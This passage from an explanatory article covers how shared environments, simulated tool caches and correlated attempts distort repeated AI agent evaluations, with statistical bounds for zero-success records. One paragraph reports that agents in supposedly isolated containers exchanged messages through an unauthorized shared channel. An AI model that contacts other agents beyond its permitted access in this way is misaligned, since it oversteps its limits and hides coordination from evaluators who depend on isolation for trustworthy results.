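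The cache also covers more of some agents' calls than others'. Agents whose earlier calls had helped to fill it found a recorded response for about 97% of their calls, compared with 76% to 91% for agents built on newer versions of GPT. The newer agents made more calls that had never been recorded, so they depended more on the live services and the simulator. Two agents in what looks like the same environment can therefore face different sources of error.

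A year later, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, trained a smaller language model to imitate online services. They collected about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses from more than 7,000 APIs, added explanations of how the services might work, and trained the model to produce the response from the request and the documentation. In their tests they set the model's temperature to zero, so it always picks the most probable next word. Identical requests should then get identical responses, including any mistakes.

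MirrorAPI imitates services from its training data much better than services it has not seen. Its responses to successful calls scored between 74 and 86 out of 100 for overlap in wording with the real response when the service was familiar, and 36 when it was not. A differently worded response can still be good, and the gap was smaller when another language model judged how well the responses fitted the request and the documentation: about 8.7 out of 10 for familiar services and 6.9 for unfamiliar ones. But an agent that relies on an unfamiliar service is still more likely to get a poor answer, and if MirrorAPI runs at temperature zero, the agent will get the same poor answer on every attempt.

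On 158 tasks for which the real services worked, several agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real services. This is good evidence that the simulator does not make the tasks easier or harder on average. It is weaker evidence about any one task, because a simulator that turned equal numbers of failures into successes and successes into failures would produce the same average.

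MirrorAPI can also make weak agents look dependable because it does not simulate lost connections. An agent that never retries a failed request succeeds on every attempt in this environment but would sometimes fail with a live service. This may have affected the benchmark's results. Agents that can go back and try another route usually do better than agents that follow a single line of reasoning, but their lead was smaller than expected with the simulated services. According to the paper, this is probably because fewer calls failed, so there was less need to try again.

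### A valid route that nobody recorded

In the more recent *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 5,144 tasks for agents that use online tools. They let a language model explore 993 real tools and recorded every call and response. The model then wrote tasks whose answers were already in the recordings, which guarantees that each task has at least one solution. During training and testing, a simulator answers the agent's calls from these recordings instead of the live tools, and returns an error when a call is too different from the recorded ones.

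For each call, the simulator first looks for an exact match. If there is none, a language model compares the call with the most similar recorded ones and decides what to return. The table shows what happened to 124,765 calls from one small model at different stages of its training.

| How the call compares with the recordings | Share of calls | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to a recorded call | 33.1% | The recorded response |
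| Different wording, same meaning | 18.4% | The recorded response |
| Different in a minor detail | 13.8% | A new response based on recorded ones |
| Different in meaning from every similar call | 34.7% | An error |

One task is to find out which of amazon.com and netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years. The recorded solution looks up each domain with a particular registration tool and finds the years 1994 and 1997. Suppose an agent calls a different tool that would give the same dates on the live internet, but nobody recorded a call to it for these domains. The simulator has nothing suitable to return, so the agent gets an error. Any other attempt that starts the same way will also get an error, because the recording is still missing. If the agent concludes each time that the information is unavailable, it will fail each attempt.

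Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give several reasons to think it is small. An agent can try again after an error, as it would with a real service. In successful attempts, about 24% of calls departed from the recorded solution, so an agent can depart from it and still reach the right answer. In failed attempts, 66.8% of calls were major departures, and Lu and colleagues explain that the errors mostly occur on calls that were wrong, such as questions about the wrong company.

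The first two points show that a missing recording doesn't always make an attempt fail, but the last is weaker evidence. The classification measures how far a call is from the recorded ones, and a correct call that nobody recorded is just as far away as a wrong one. The paper found many major departures in failed attempts, but this would also happen if correct, unrecorded calls caused many of the failures. Sending a sample of the rejected calls to the live tools would show how many should have been answered.

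Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.5% of Firefly's 200 test tasks on an average attempt, and 57% at least once in sixteen attempts. If its chance had been 44.5% on every task, sixteen independent attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, it failed all sixteen attempts on 43% of the tasks. The small model that had trained in the simulator also solved 57% at least once, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 54% and 53%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the small model lacks the capacity for the remaining tasks and that larger models would solve more, but none of the three Claude models did. Missing recordings, mistakes in the answer key, or tasks that are hard for all of the models could explain why such different models reached similar totals. However, similar totals don't prove that the models failed on the same tasks.

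Recordings can also produce successes that would not recur with live tools. The simulator treats two searches as equivalent if, for instance, one uses the plural of a word and the other the singular, though a real search engine might return different pages for them. An agent with a slightly wrong search term therefore gets the recorded page, and the answer with it, on every attempt. Tools whose output normally changes, such as weather services, also always return the one response that the answer key was based on. Fair scoring requires this, but the agent never has to cope with a changed response.

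### Deterministic simulators

A deterministic simulator can answer calls that nobody has recorded, but its fixed rules can make an agent fail every time, even when the agent varies its approach. The ticket system in the pipeline task might find a ticket only if the search contains a word from the ticket's title. If the colleague's report is titled "Wrong totals in sales table", an agent that searches for "pipeline error" finds nothing. On the next attempt, it may search for "pipeline failure" or "broken pipeline" and still find nothing. If the title had contained "pipeline", all three searches would have worked, and the agent would have looked reliably good at using a ticket system.

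Fixed timing can also help an agent. A simulated database may save every change immediately, while a real one sometimes takes a moment. An agent that never checks whether its change has taken effect will succeed on every simulated attempt, but its success depends on immediate saving, which many real systems lack.

The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets AI systems play dozens of Atari 2600 games, originally had an extreme version of this problem. Each game always started in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same outcome. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the consequences in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with a program called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the score that followed. In each new game, it repeats the best sequence so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one.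 It needs to try each action only once at any point in a sequence, because the result never changes.

After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, while DQN, a neural network that learns to choose actions from the screen image, averaged 3,501. The Brute also beat DQN at Space Invaders, but it lost badly at the other three games in the test and scored almost nothing at Freeway. Memorization was not always enough for a high score, but where it was, nobody could tell from the score whether a program had learned to play the game or had only found a good list of button presses.

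Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions* to distinguish programs that respond to the screen from those that replay a memorized sequence. At every step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the program's new action and repeating the previous one. A program that watches the screen can correct for this a moment later, but a memorized sequence soon stops matching the state of the game. When the experimenters repeated the whole test with sticky actions, the Brute's score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's hardly changed. Random starting positions were less effective. The game remained deterministic after the start, so programs like the Brute still did well.

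Sticky actions soon became a common setting. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) switched them on by default in their research software, *Dopamine*. They found that sticky actions usually lowered scores somewhat but did not change the ranking of the two learning methods they compared. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) point out in *STORI* that a program that copes with sticky actions may still do badly with other kinds of randomness, such as a ball that sometimes bounces off a block without destroying it.

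The comparison with language-model agents is limited because the Brute improved by remembering its earlier games, and a proper evaluation clears an agent's history after every attempt. The agent therefore cannot build up a list of winning actions over thirty fresh attempts. However, it could have memorized winning actions during training if its developers used the same tasks in the same simulator, and the thirty attempts would then repeat them. Altering some tool responses during the test is one way to apply the idea of sticky actions to such agents.

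### When every attempt succeeds

ρ does not change if one swaps the labels "success" and "failure", so a run of successes can mislead an evaluator as badly as a run of failures. Suppose the forgotten copy of the old library is present in 20% of the environments for the pipeline task and guarantees success there, while the agent succeeds 30% of the time in the rest. Its average success rate is 44%. An evaluator who builds one environment and runs thirty attempts has a 20% chance of seeing thirty successes. If each attempt had its own freshly drawn environment, the chance of thirty successes would be about one in 50 billion.

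The evaluator in this example would report a pass^30 of 100%, which suggests that a company could let the agent work on its data unsupervised. But in most other environments, the agent would fail more often than it succeeds. Further attempts in the same container would make the result look even more convincing.

A shared cause may also be harder to notice when it makes attempts succeed, because thirty successes look like the work of a good agent, while thirty failures give an evaluator an obvious reason to check whether the task is broken. CAISI found the copying on Cybench by reading transcripts. For the pipeline task, a transcript would show whether the agent had used the forgotten library or compared the faulty program with its backup.

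### Identical copies, leftover state and live channels

The examples above all occur even with perfect resets, because each attempt receives an identical copy of the cause. The table compares these copied causes with state left over from earlier attempts and with live channels, through which attempts affect each other while running.

| | Identical copies | Leftover state | Live channels |
|---|---|---|---|
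| Example | Every container has the same outdated page | An attempt reads notes from an earlier one | Attempts compete for the memory of one machine |
| Does the order of attempts matter? | No | Yes | Only if it changes which attempts overlap |
| What removes the dependence? | Using more environments | A complete reset | Separate machines, storage and networks |

Comparing success rates across attempts can help an evaluator find a shared cause. If every attempt starts from an identical copy of the environment, the thirtieth has the same chance of success as the first, so when later attempts do better or worse than earlier ones, something may have survived the resets. If attempts do worse when many run together than when each runs alone, they are probably sharing a limited resource. A few attempts of each kind will reveal only large effects, and a steady success rate doesn't rule out an outdated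 page that affects every attempt.

Something left behind by one attempt can also become part of the identical starting state of every later attempt. While StableToolBench's cache is still growing, the first attempt to make a call may store an invented response that later attempts then receive, so the order of the attempts matters. Once the evaluator freezes the cache, new attempts can no longer affect each other through it and their order stops mattering, but they all start with the same invented response.

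Attempts are often linked by equipment they share while running, such as the service that runs the model. Anthropic noticed that its success rates varied with the time of day, probably because this service responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has not measured this effect. Attempts that run in the same busy hour may all lose time to slow responses, even if each has a fresh container on its own machine. Anthropic suggests running evaluations at several times and on several days to average out the effect.

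Agents can also create a channel themselves. In August 2026, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated containers had exchanged messages through an unauthorized shared channel (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Giving each attempt a fresh copy of the snapshot would not close such a channel, so the evaluator also has to check what the containers can reach while they are running.

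## Whether the model's own randomness makes attempts independent

An evaluator may accept that all thirty attempts at the pipeline task begin with the same outdated page and still regard them as independent, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The argument has three steps:

1. The model samples its output, so attempts from the same snapshot soon contain different text.
2. Earlier text influences later choices, so small differences grow into different commands and different attempted solutions.
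3. Thirty attempts in one environment therefore explore many routes, and their outcomes are independent.

Experiments support the claims about sampling and growing differences, but those claims don't establish that attempts are independent overall. Sampling makes attempts independent in a fixed environment, just as thirty rolls of one die are independent of each other. If the die may be loaded, though, those rolls reveal little about other dice, and repeated attempts in one environment may likewise reveal little about performance in others.

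### How quickly attempts diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 attempts on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two agent programs, R2E-Gym and their own nano-agent, and ran each combination ten times per task at each of two temperatures, which control how random the choice of words is. They compared pairs of attempts at the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, the median first difference was at the fifth token when it ran with nano-agent at its recommended temperature. Across the models they examined, attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

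Attempts can differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token and should in theory produce the same output every time. For DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature to zero only moved the median point at which attempts first differed from token 5 to token 56. Computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can change with the hardware and with how many requests a server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

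In one of the temperature-zero cases, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a task involving Django, a widely used web framework, had the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

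The success rate over the whole benchmark was no steadier at temperature zero. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average success rate with nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, but did not affect Devstral-2, a larger coding model. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore change the success rate without making results repeatable.

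Other experiments also found that results vary at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, compared two set-ups that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have had the same results. Yet on 113 of 980 tasks, the first attempt passed in one set-up and failed in the other. Answers also vary when the model uses no tools. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated an identical request at temperature zero and found that about 24% of answers from GPT-4o-mini and 9% from a small Llama model were distinct. At temperature 0.7, almost every repeat gave a new answer.

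### Different text, same mistake

A model can word its replies differently on each attempt and still take nearly the same steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 small office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were deterministic simulations, so all variation came from the models. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons, but the sequences of tools were very similar, scoring 0.87 on average on a scale where 1 means that every attempt called the same tools in the same order.

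The details of the calls, such as search terms and date formats, varied more, with an average similarity of 0.69, but the amount of variation did not predict whether the agent succeeded. Models succeeded more often on the tasks where their tool sequences were most consistent (90% of the time, compared with 61% on the rest). Much of the randomness therefore had no effect on the outcome. These tasks needed only a few calls each, which limits the possible routes, so longer tasks may show more variety.

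Larger tasks can still lead nearly every attempt into the same mistake. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy in a container that also held AstroSage, a specialist astronomy model. The language model behind the agents scored 96.7% when it answered directly, while AstroSage scored only 67.1%. Ignoring AstroSage would have worked best, but the agents used it in 99.8% of 2,160 attempts and scored 68.5% on average. These attempts covered 432 combinations of instructions, time limits, model sizes and other settings, so they varied far more than thirty repeats of one agent would. Most of them still relied on AstroSage because it was available in the container.

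Agents can also repeat a much more specific error. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 85 difficult repairs and additions to scientific simulation software. Three of the tasks involved gas cooling in PLUTO, a program for simulating astrophysical gases, and each had a fault in a different quantity. In nine failed attempts across these three tasks, agents changed a natural logarithm to a base-10 logarithm in a routine that did not contain the fault. OpenAI's Astra made this change in all three of its attempts at one task. On another, it found the real fault in one attempt, so the mistake was avoidable there.

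The agents' own tests missed the mistake because they compared the altered program only with itself. Geng and colleagues used a model to help review the attempts, and no second reviewer repeated the review. They do not claim to know why the agents chose the logarithm. But the repeated edit in the records shows that new random choices do not guarantee a new idea, and that failures can be correlated across tasks that share a codebase.

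### What variety of routes can achieve

Sampling does reduce the correlation when it leads the agent to try approaches with different obstacles. Suppose the documentation page is outdated in half of the environments for the pipeline task. An attempt that follows an outdated page always fails, and every other attempt succeeds 60% of the time. The table shows how ρ, the correlation between attempts in the same environment, depends on how often the agent follows the page.

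| Attempts that follow the page | Success with an outdated page | Success with a current page | ρ | Thirty attempts in one environment count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 60% | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 0.09 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 54% | 60% | 0.004 | 27 |

An agent that seldom follows the page produces nearly independent results. If an agent follows the page on half of its attempts, thirty attempts give less than a third of the information that thirty independent attempts would, even though a reader of the transcripts would see two quite different approaches.

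Varied attempts still fail together if every route meets the same obstacle. When the mirror lacks a package that every repair needs, thirty different repairs will all fail. To judge whether attempts are nearly independent, an evaluator has to know how often they take routes that avoid the environment's particular obstacles, which can't be measured by counting differences in their text.

### Estimating the correlation from published results

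Bjarnason and colleagues report results that can be used to estimate how strongly repeated attempts agree. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. These figures are too close together for every task to have the same success probability.

A *beta-binomial model* allows the probability to differ between tasks. It assumes that each task's success probability comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Attempts at one task are independent once its probability is given. The average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The model predicts

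pass^5 = [*a*(*a* + 1)(*a* + 2)(*a* + 3)(*a* + 4)] / [*s*(*s* + 1)(*s* + 2)(*s* + 3)(*s* + 4)],

where *s* = *a* + *b*. Replacing *a* with *b* in the numerator gives the probability that all five attempts fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives pass@5.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not fit this model, so the estimates here are a new calculation from their published averages. With the average success rate fixed at 34.4%, the correlation is the only free parameter. A correlation of 0.56 reproduces the measured pass^5, and 0.62 reproduces the measured pass@5. At 0.6, the model gives a pass@5 of 53.9% and a pass^5 of 16.9%, both within about 1.5 points of the measured values. Under the model with that correlation, the agent's chance of success is below 5% on about 37% of the tasks and above 95% on about 10% of them.

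The fitted model also predicts how much the overall success rate should vary between runs, which the fit did not use. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation over 500 tasks should be about 1.3 percentage points. If every task had the same success probability, it should be 2.1. The measured value was 1.5. Ten runs are too few to show which prediction is right for this agent alone, but Devstral-2 with nano-agent gives a clearer result. Its pass@1 of 63.5%, pass@5 of 76.2% and pass^5 of 49.1% imply a correlation of about 0.72, which predicts a standard deviation of 1.1 points. This matches the measured value, while equal probabilities would again give about 2.1.

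The correlation depends on the agent program as well as the model. With R2E-Gym at temperature zero, Devstral-2's pass@1 was 35.4% and its pass@5 was 24.9 percentage points higher, which implies a correlation of only about 0.5. The two Devstral-2 results used slightly different temperatures, but the difference in programs probably matters more, because temperature hardly changed this model's success rate with either program.

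Every run used the same 500 tasks in the same containers, so the differences between runs measure only the variation that remains when those are fixed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These numbers are right for deciding which agent does better on this benchmark in its current form, but more runs would not show whether the improvement holds in other containers.

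### Other measured correlations

Geng and colleagues report that in 28% of the combinations of agent and task, the agent both succeeded and failed in its first three valid attempts. The agents differed widely. Astra had mixed results on 8 of the 85 tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi on 29 and Google's Gemini on 33.

These counts give a correlation without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, three independent attempts have mixed results with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). Astra's overall success rate was 63.1%, so if that were its probability on every task, it should have had mixed results on about 59 tasks. Dividing the actual 8 by 59 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a correlation of about 0.87. Gemini's success rate was below 40%, and the same calculation puts its correlation below about 0.46. Both agents had the same tasks and containers,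 but a second attempt by Gemini added much more information than a second attempt by Astra.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that attempts at the same question had correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents. On the hardest GAIA questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised accuracy from 6.6% to 44.2% and the correlation from 0.30 to 0.63.

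Wiedmann and colleagues report similar-looking correlations that measure something different. Their groups are configurations of the agent, each run five times on the same task, and their outcome is a score rather than a pass or fail. Differences between configurations explained 39% of the variation among completed attempts. When attempts that scored little better than a trivial answer were left out, that share rose to 46%, and differences between repeats of one configuration made up the other 54%. The environment for a task stayed the same across configurations, so its effect could not appear in either share, and these results are not evidence that the environment matters little.

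| Study | Attempts in one group share | Correlation | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, two agents | A software task and its container | About 0.6 and 0.72 | Calculated from pass rates |
| Geng and colleagues, Astra | A scientific coding task and its container | About 0.87 | Calculated from mixed results |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | A question | 0.30 to 0.77 | Published |
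| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | A question | 0.50 to 0.71 | Published |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | An agent configuration, on one task | 0.39 or 0.46 | Published |

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning. Even the figures for questions and coding tasks count the environment's effects differently. Mustahsan and colleagues tested some agents with live web search and counted slow or changing responses as variation between attempts at the same question. If an evaluator replaced the live pages with a recording, a bad page would affect every attempt at a question equally. Its effect would then count as a difference between questions rather than between attempts, which would raise the correlation even if the agent and the questions stayed the same.

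### Task difficulty and environment effects

SWE-bench Verified has one container for each task, so none of these correlations estimates ρ for several environments built for one task. If DeepSWE-preview fails a task ten times, the results don't show whether the task is too hard for it or the container has an obstacle that most other containers for the task would lack.

Repeated attempts in the existing containers cannot show how much of the difference between tasks in DeepSWE-preview's results comes from the containers. Two extreme explanations fit the results equally well. If the tasks differ in difficulty and the choice of container makes no difference, a fresh environment for every attempt would leave pass@5 at 52.9% and pass^5 at 15.5%. If all the tasks are equally hard on average and the differences come entirely from the containers that engineers happened to build, fresh environments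 would change pass@5 to about 88% and pass^5 to about 0.5%, the values for a success probability of 34.4% on every task. The second explanation isn't believable as it stands, because some software faults are plainly harder to repair than others, but the containers could still explain part of the difference.

Even a small share would matter. DeepSWE-preview's fitted correlation is 0.6, and the table shows several assumed ways to split the variation behind it between tasks and environments. The table uses benchmark averages, so individual tasks could have higher or lower values.

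| Share of the differences between tasks that comes from their environments | Resulting ρ within a task | Thirty attempts in one environment count as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 2.2 |
| All | 0.60 | 1.6 |

If environments account for only a tenth of the apparent differences between tasks, thirty attempts in one environment give about as much information as six independent attempts at that task. The benchmark's published results are compatible with every row of the table.

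### A design that separates the two

An evaluator can separate the effects by building several environments for each task and running several attempts in each. The variance of a single outcome then has three parts:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between environments for the same task + variance between attempts in the same environment.

Comparing pairs of attempts shows how large each part is. Two attempts at the same task in the same environment share the task's difficulty and the environment's peculiarities, so their covariance is the sum of the task and environment variances. If the environments are drawn separately, the attempts share only the difficulty, and their covariance is the task variance. Subtracting the second covariance from the first gives the environment variance. Dividing this by the sum of the environment and attempt variances gives the average ρ within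 a task.

For the pipeline task and others like it, the evaluator might build two environments per task, with different package versions and documentation pages, and run the agent twice in each. If two results for the same task agree more often when they come from the same environment than from different ones, the environments affect the agent's chances. Two environments provide very little evidence about any one task, but the evaluator can pool the comparison over many tasks. For 500 tasks, this design needs 2,000 attempts per agent, fewer than half of the 5,000 that Bjarnason and colleagues used for each configuration. The main work would be building 500 more environments.

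An evaluator needs several environments per task to distinguish the environment's effect from the task's difficulty, and repeated attempts in the same environment to distinguish it from the model's sampling. One attempt per environment still gives a valid estimate of the average success rate, and spreading a fixed number of attempts over as many environments as possible makes that estimate most precise. Mustahsan and colleagues show that if the variance between questions is five times the variance between attempts, 100 questions with four attempts each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten questions with forty attempts each. The same formula applies to environments. However, an evaluator who also wants to know ρ must repeat some attempts in the same environment.

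## What zero successes in one environment can show

An agent that fails thirty attempts in a row may still have some chance of success, and evaluators usually report how large that chance could be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises, and it reaches 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

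This value is the 95% upper bound. If the success rate were any higher, a *zero-success record*, meaning a set of attempts that all failed, would occur less than 5% of the time. After 30 attempts with no successes, the bound is 9.5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, applies the same formula to robots that never failed in testing, and bounds their failure rate at 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The bound is close to 3/*n*, so statisticians call it the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

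Even when the formula applies, a 9.5% upper bound is weak. An agent with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in thirty further attempts. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 consecutive failures, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

### What the formula assumes

The formula rests on four premises:

1. Every attempt has the same probability of success, and the evaluator's claim is about that probability.
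2. The attempts are independent, so a failure does not make the next failure more likely.
3. The evaluator chose the environment and the number of attempts before seeing any results.
4. The scorer recognizes every success.

Reusing an environment does not affect the last two premises, but whether the first two still hold depends on the claim. If the claim is about *p*_E, the agent's success rate in the environment the evaluator built, all four premises can hold, and thirty failures show that *p*_E is below 9.5%. If the claim is about *p*, the average over the population of environments, the second premise fails because all thirty attempts share an environment. *Physical AI* contains a similar warning about robot trials, which may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

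### Thirty failures at the pipeline task

In the pipeline example, 40% of environments lack a necessary package and the agent succeeds 30% of the time in the others, so *p* is 18%. Thirty attempts in one environment all fail with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7^30, or about 0.40, almost entirely because of environments without the package. The evaluator would then report with 95% confidence that *p* is below 9.5%. This happens about 40% of the time, although a 95% bound should be wrong at most 5% of the time.

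Spreading the same thirty attempts over six environments, with five attempts in each, reduces the probability of zero successes to (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7^5)^6, or about 0.016. With thirty environments and one attempt in each, the probability is 0.82^30, or about 0.003.

Kaur measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Here the first could be that the agent cannot repair any pipeline, which would make thirty failures certain, and the second could be that it succeeds 18% of the time, as in the example. Thirty failures in one environment are only 2.5 times as probable under the first as under the second. An evaluator who initially thought the two equally likely would then give the first a probability of about 71%. Thirty failures in thirty environments are about 385 times as probable under the first, which would raise its probability to 99.7%.

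More attempts in the same environment would not strengthen the evidence, because the probability of zero successes never falls below 0.40. If the agent makes one attempt in each of six separate environments, the probability that all six fail is 0.30, so six such failures are better evidence than any number of failures in one container. After thirty failures in one container, an evaluator who knew the make-up of the population would be more than 99.99% sure that this container lacked the package, but would still expect the agent to have an 18% success rate in the next environment.

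Published results also contain far more zero-success records than independent attempts would produce. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and the agent succeeded in 19.5% of the runs. If every run had a 19.5% chance of success, about 23 tasks would have had no successes, but 83 had none. Differences in difficulty between the tasks may explain most of the excess. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, found that a task's score on a single layout was unreliable and that layouts differed noticeably in difficulty.

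### Why the effective sample size is only an approximation

Replacing *n* in the formula with the effective sample size gives a more cautious bound, but still the wrong probability for a zero-success record. For thirty attempts in one pipeline environment, the effective sample size is 5.7, which raises the bound from 9.5% to about 41%. The formula then gives a zero-success probability of 0.82^5.7, or about 0.32, while the true value is 0.40.

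The effective sample size captures only the spread of the success rate. In the pipeline example, *p*_E takes only two values, 0 and 0.3. A second population could have the same *p* and the same ρ, the correlation between attempts in one environment, but success rates that follow a smooth beta distribution. Very few of its environments would have a success rate of 0. The table compares the two populations.

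| | 30 attempts in one environment all fail | 300 attempts in one environment all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline example, with two kinds of environment | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Beta distribution with the same *p* and ρ | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Formula with the effective sample size | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The formula's prediction is too low for the first population and too high for the second. Kaur also calls the substitution a rough heuristic and notes that the exact interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model or a similar method that represents the dependence directly. Such a model is an improvement only if it has roughly the right shape. For example, a beta distribution fitted to the pipeline example's *p* and ρ would understate the probability of 300 failures by a factor of about 30.

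Ignoring correlation causes an error in the same direction whatever the shape of the distribution of *p*_E. For a given average success rate, any variation in *p*_E makes thirty failures more probable, because environments with low success rates raise that probability more than environments with high rates lower it. An uncorrected upper bound on the average success rate is therefore always too low.

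### A bound that counts environments

An evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by counting environments instead of attempts. The evaluator draws *K* environments independently from the population, runs *m* attempts in each, and counts an environment as a success if any of its attempts succeeds. Let *q* be the probability that a newly drawn environment counts as a success. All *K* environments fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*K*, so if they all do, the 95% upper bound on *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*).

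The same number is also an upper bound on *p*. In any environment, the chance of at least one success in *m* attempts is at least *p*_E, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Averaging both over the population shows that *q* is at least *p*. If *p* were above the bound, *q* would be too, and a record with no successes would have a probability below 5%.

If no attempt succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is 95% with one environment, 26% with ten and 9.5% with thirty. The table compares four ways to divide thirty attempts among environments.

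| Environments × attempts in each | Probability of thirty failures in the pipeline example | Upper bound if all attempts were independent | Upper bound from counting environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 0.40 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 6 × 5 | 0.016 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 10 × 3 | 0.007 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 30 × 1 | 0.003 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A bound of 95% after thirty failures is correct for an evaluator who knows nothing about how much environments differ, although it looks absurd. If the agent always succeeds in 94% of environments and always fails in the rest, its average success rate is 94%, but 6% of evaluators who build one environment would see only failures. Lowering the bound requires more environments or an assumption that rules out this kind of population.

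The bound holds even when attempts in the same environment are not independent, for example because of leftover files or competition for memory, as long as the first attempt in each environment starts clean and nothing connects the environments.

Repeated attempts in the same environments do not lower the bound. Six environments with no successes give a bound of 39% whether the agent makes one attempt in each or five. If success rates hardly varied between environments, thirty failed attempts would have justified a bound near 9.5%. The evaluator gives up that precision to protect against variation. Repeats still make the evaluator more likely to see a success if the agent is capable of one. In the pipeline example, six single attempts all fail 30% of the time, but six sets of five all fail only 1.6% of the time. If all thirty attempts fail, the 39% bound also applies to the agent's chance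 of succeeding at least once in five attempts in a new environment, which is a stronger claim than a bound on one attempt.

The method is less useful once an environment has produced a success, because *q* can be much larger than *p*. In the pipeline example, with thirty attempts per environment, *q* is 60% and *p* is 18%. A bound on *q* would then be of little use for estimating the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

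The environments must also be independent draws from the population. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) meets this condition in its statistical model, which draws random seeds for its tests independently and treats repeated trials as independent only for a given robot, seed and task. *JustRUA* instead runs its 23 least predictable tasks on four layouts fixed in advance. Every version of the agent gets the same layouts, which makes comparisons fairer, but failures on all four would not bound the success rate on other layouts. The paper describes this test set as a tool for comparing designs rather than a substitute for a full evaluation.

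### Failures at separate milestones

Some tests record failures on parts of a task instead of the whole. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested models on tasks they rarely completed. They divided each task into ordered milestones and tested the agent on each one separately, starting from a state in which the earlier milestones had already been passed. In the pipeline task, the milestones could be finding the fault, installing a package, repairing the code and producing the correct table. If an agent must pass all four and has a 10% chance at each, its chance of completing the task is 0.01%. A few dozen short tests can therefore put a limit on a probability that would take many thousands of complete attempts to measure.

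*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes one of these results. Phuong and colleagues had given two Gemini 1.0 models ten runs at each of the four milestones of a task called "Implement paper", and both models failed every run. Using the upper end of a 97.5% Bayesian interval, they put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below one in 2,700, but they made no claim about an agent that keeps trying.

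Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many times an agent could try before its chance of completing the task exceeds 1%. They count each try at a single milestone separately, so one complete attempt can use up to four tries. If the four milestones have the same success probability *r* and all forty tests are independent, the probability that every test fails is (1 − *r*)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives an *r* of about 8.8%. Unequal probabilities would give a smaller product, so the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.

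If every failure erases all progress, the agent must pass the four milestones in a row. In *B* tries, such a run can end at *B* − 3 different points, so the chance of completion is at most (*B* − 3)/16,600. This bound is no more than 1% for up to 169 tries. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185 tries. If the agent instead makes complete attempts that each start from the beginning, the limit is 166 attempts.

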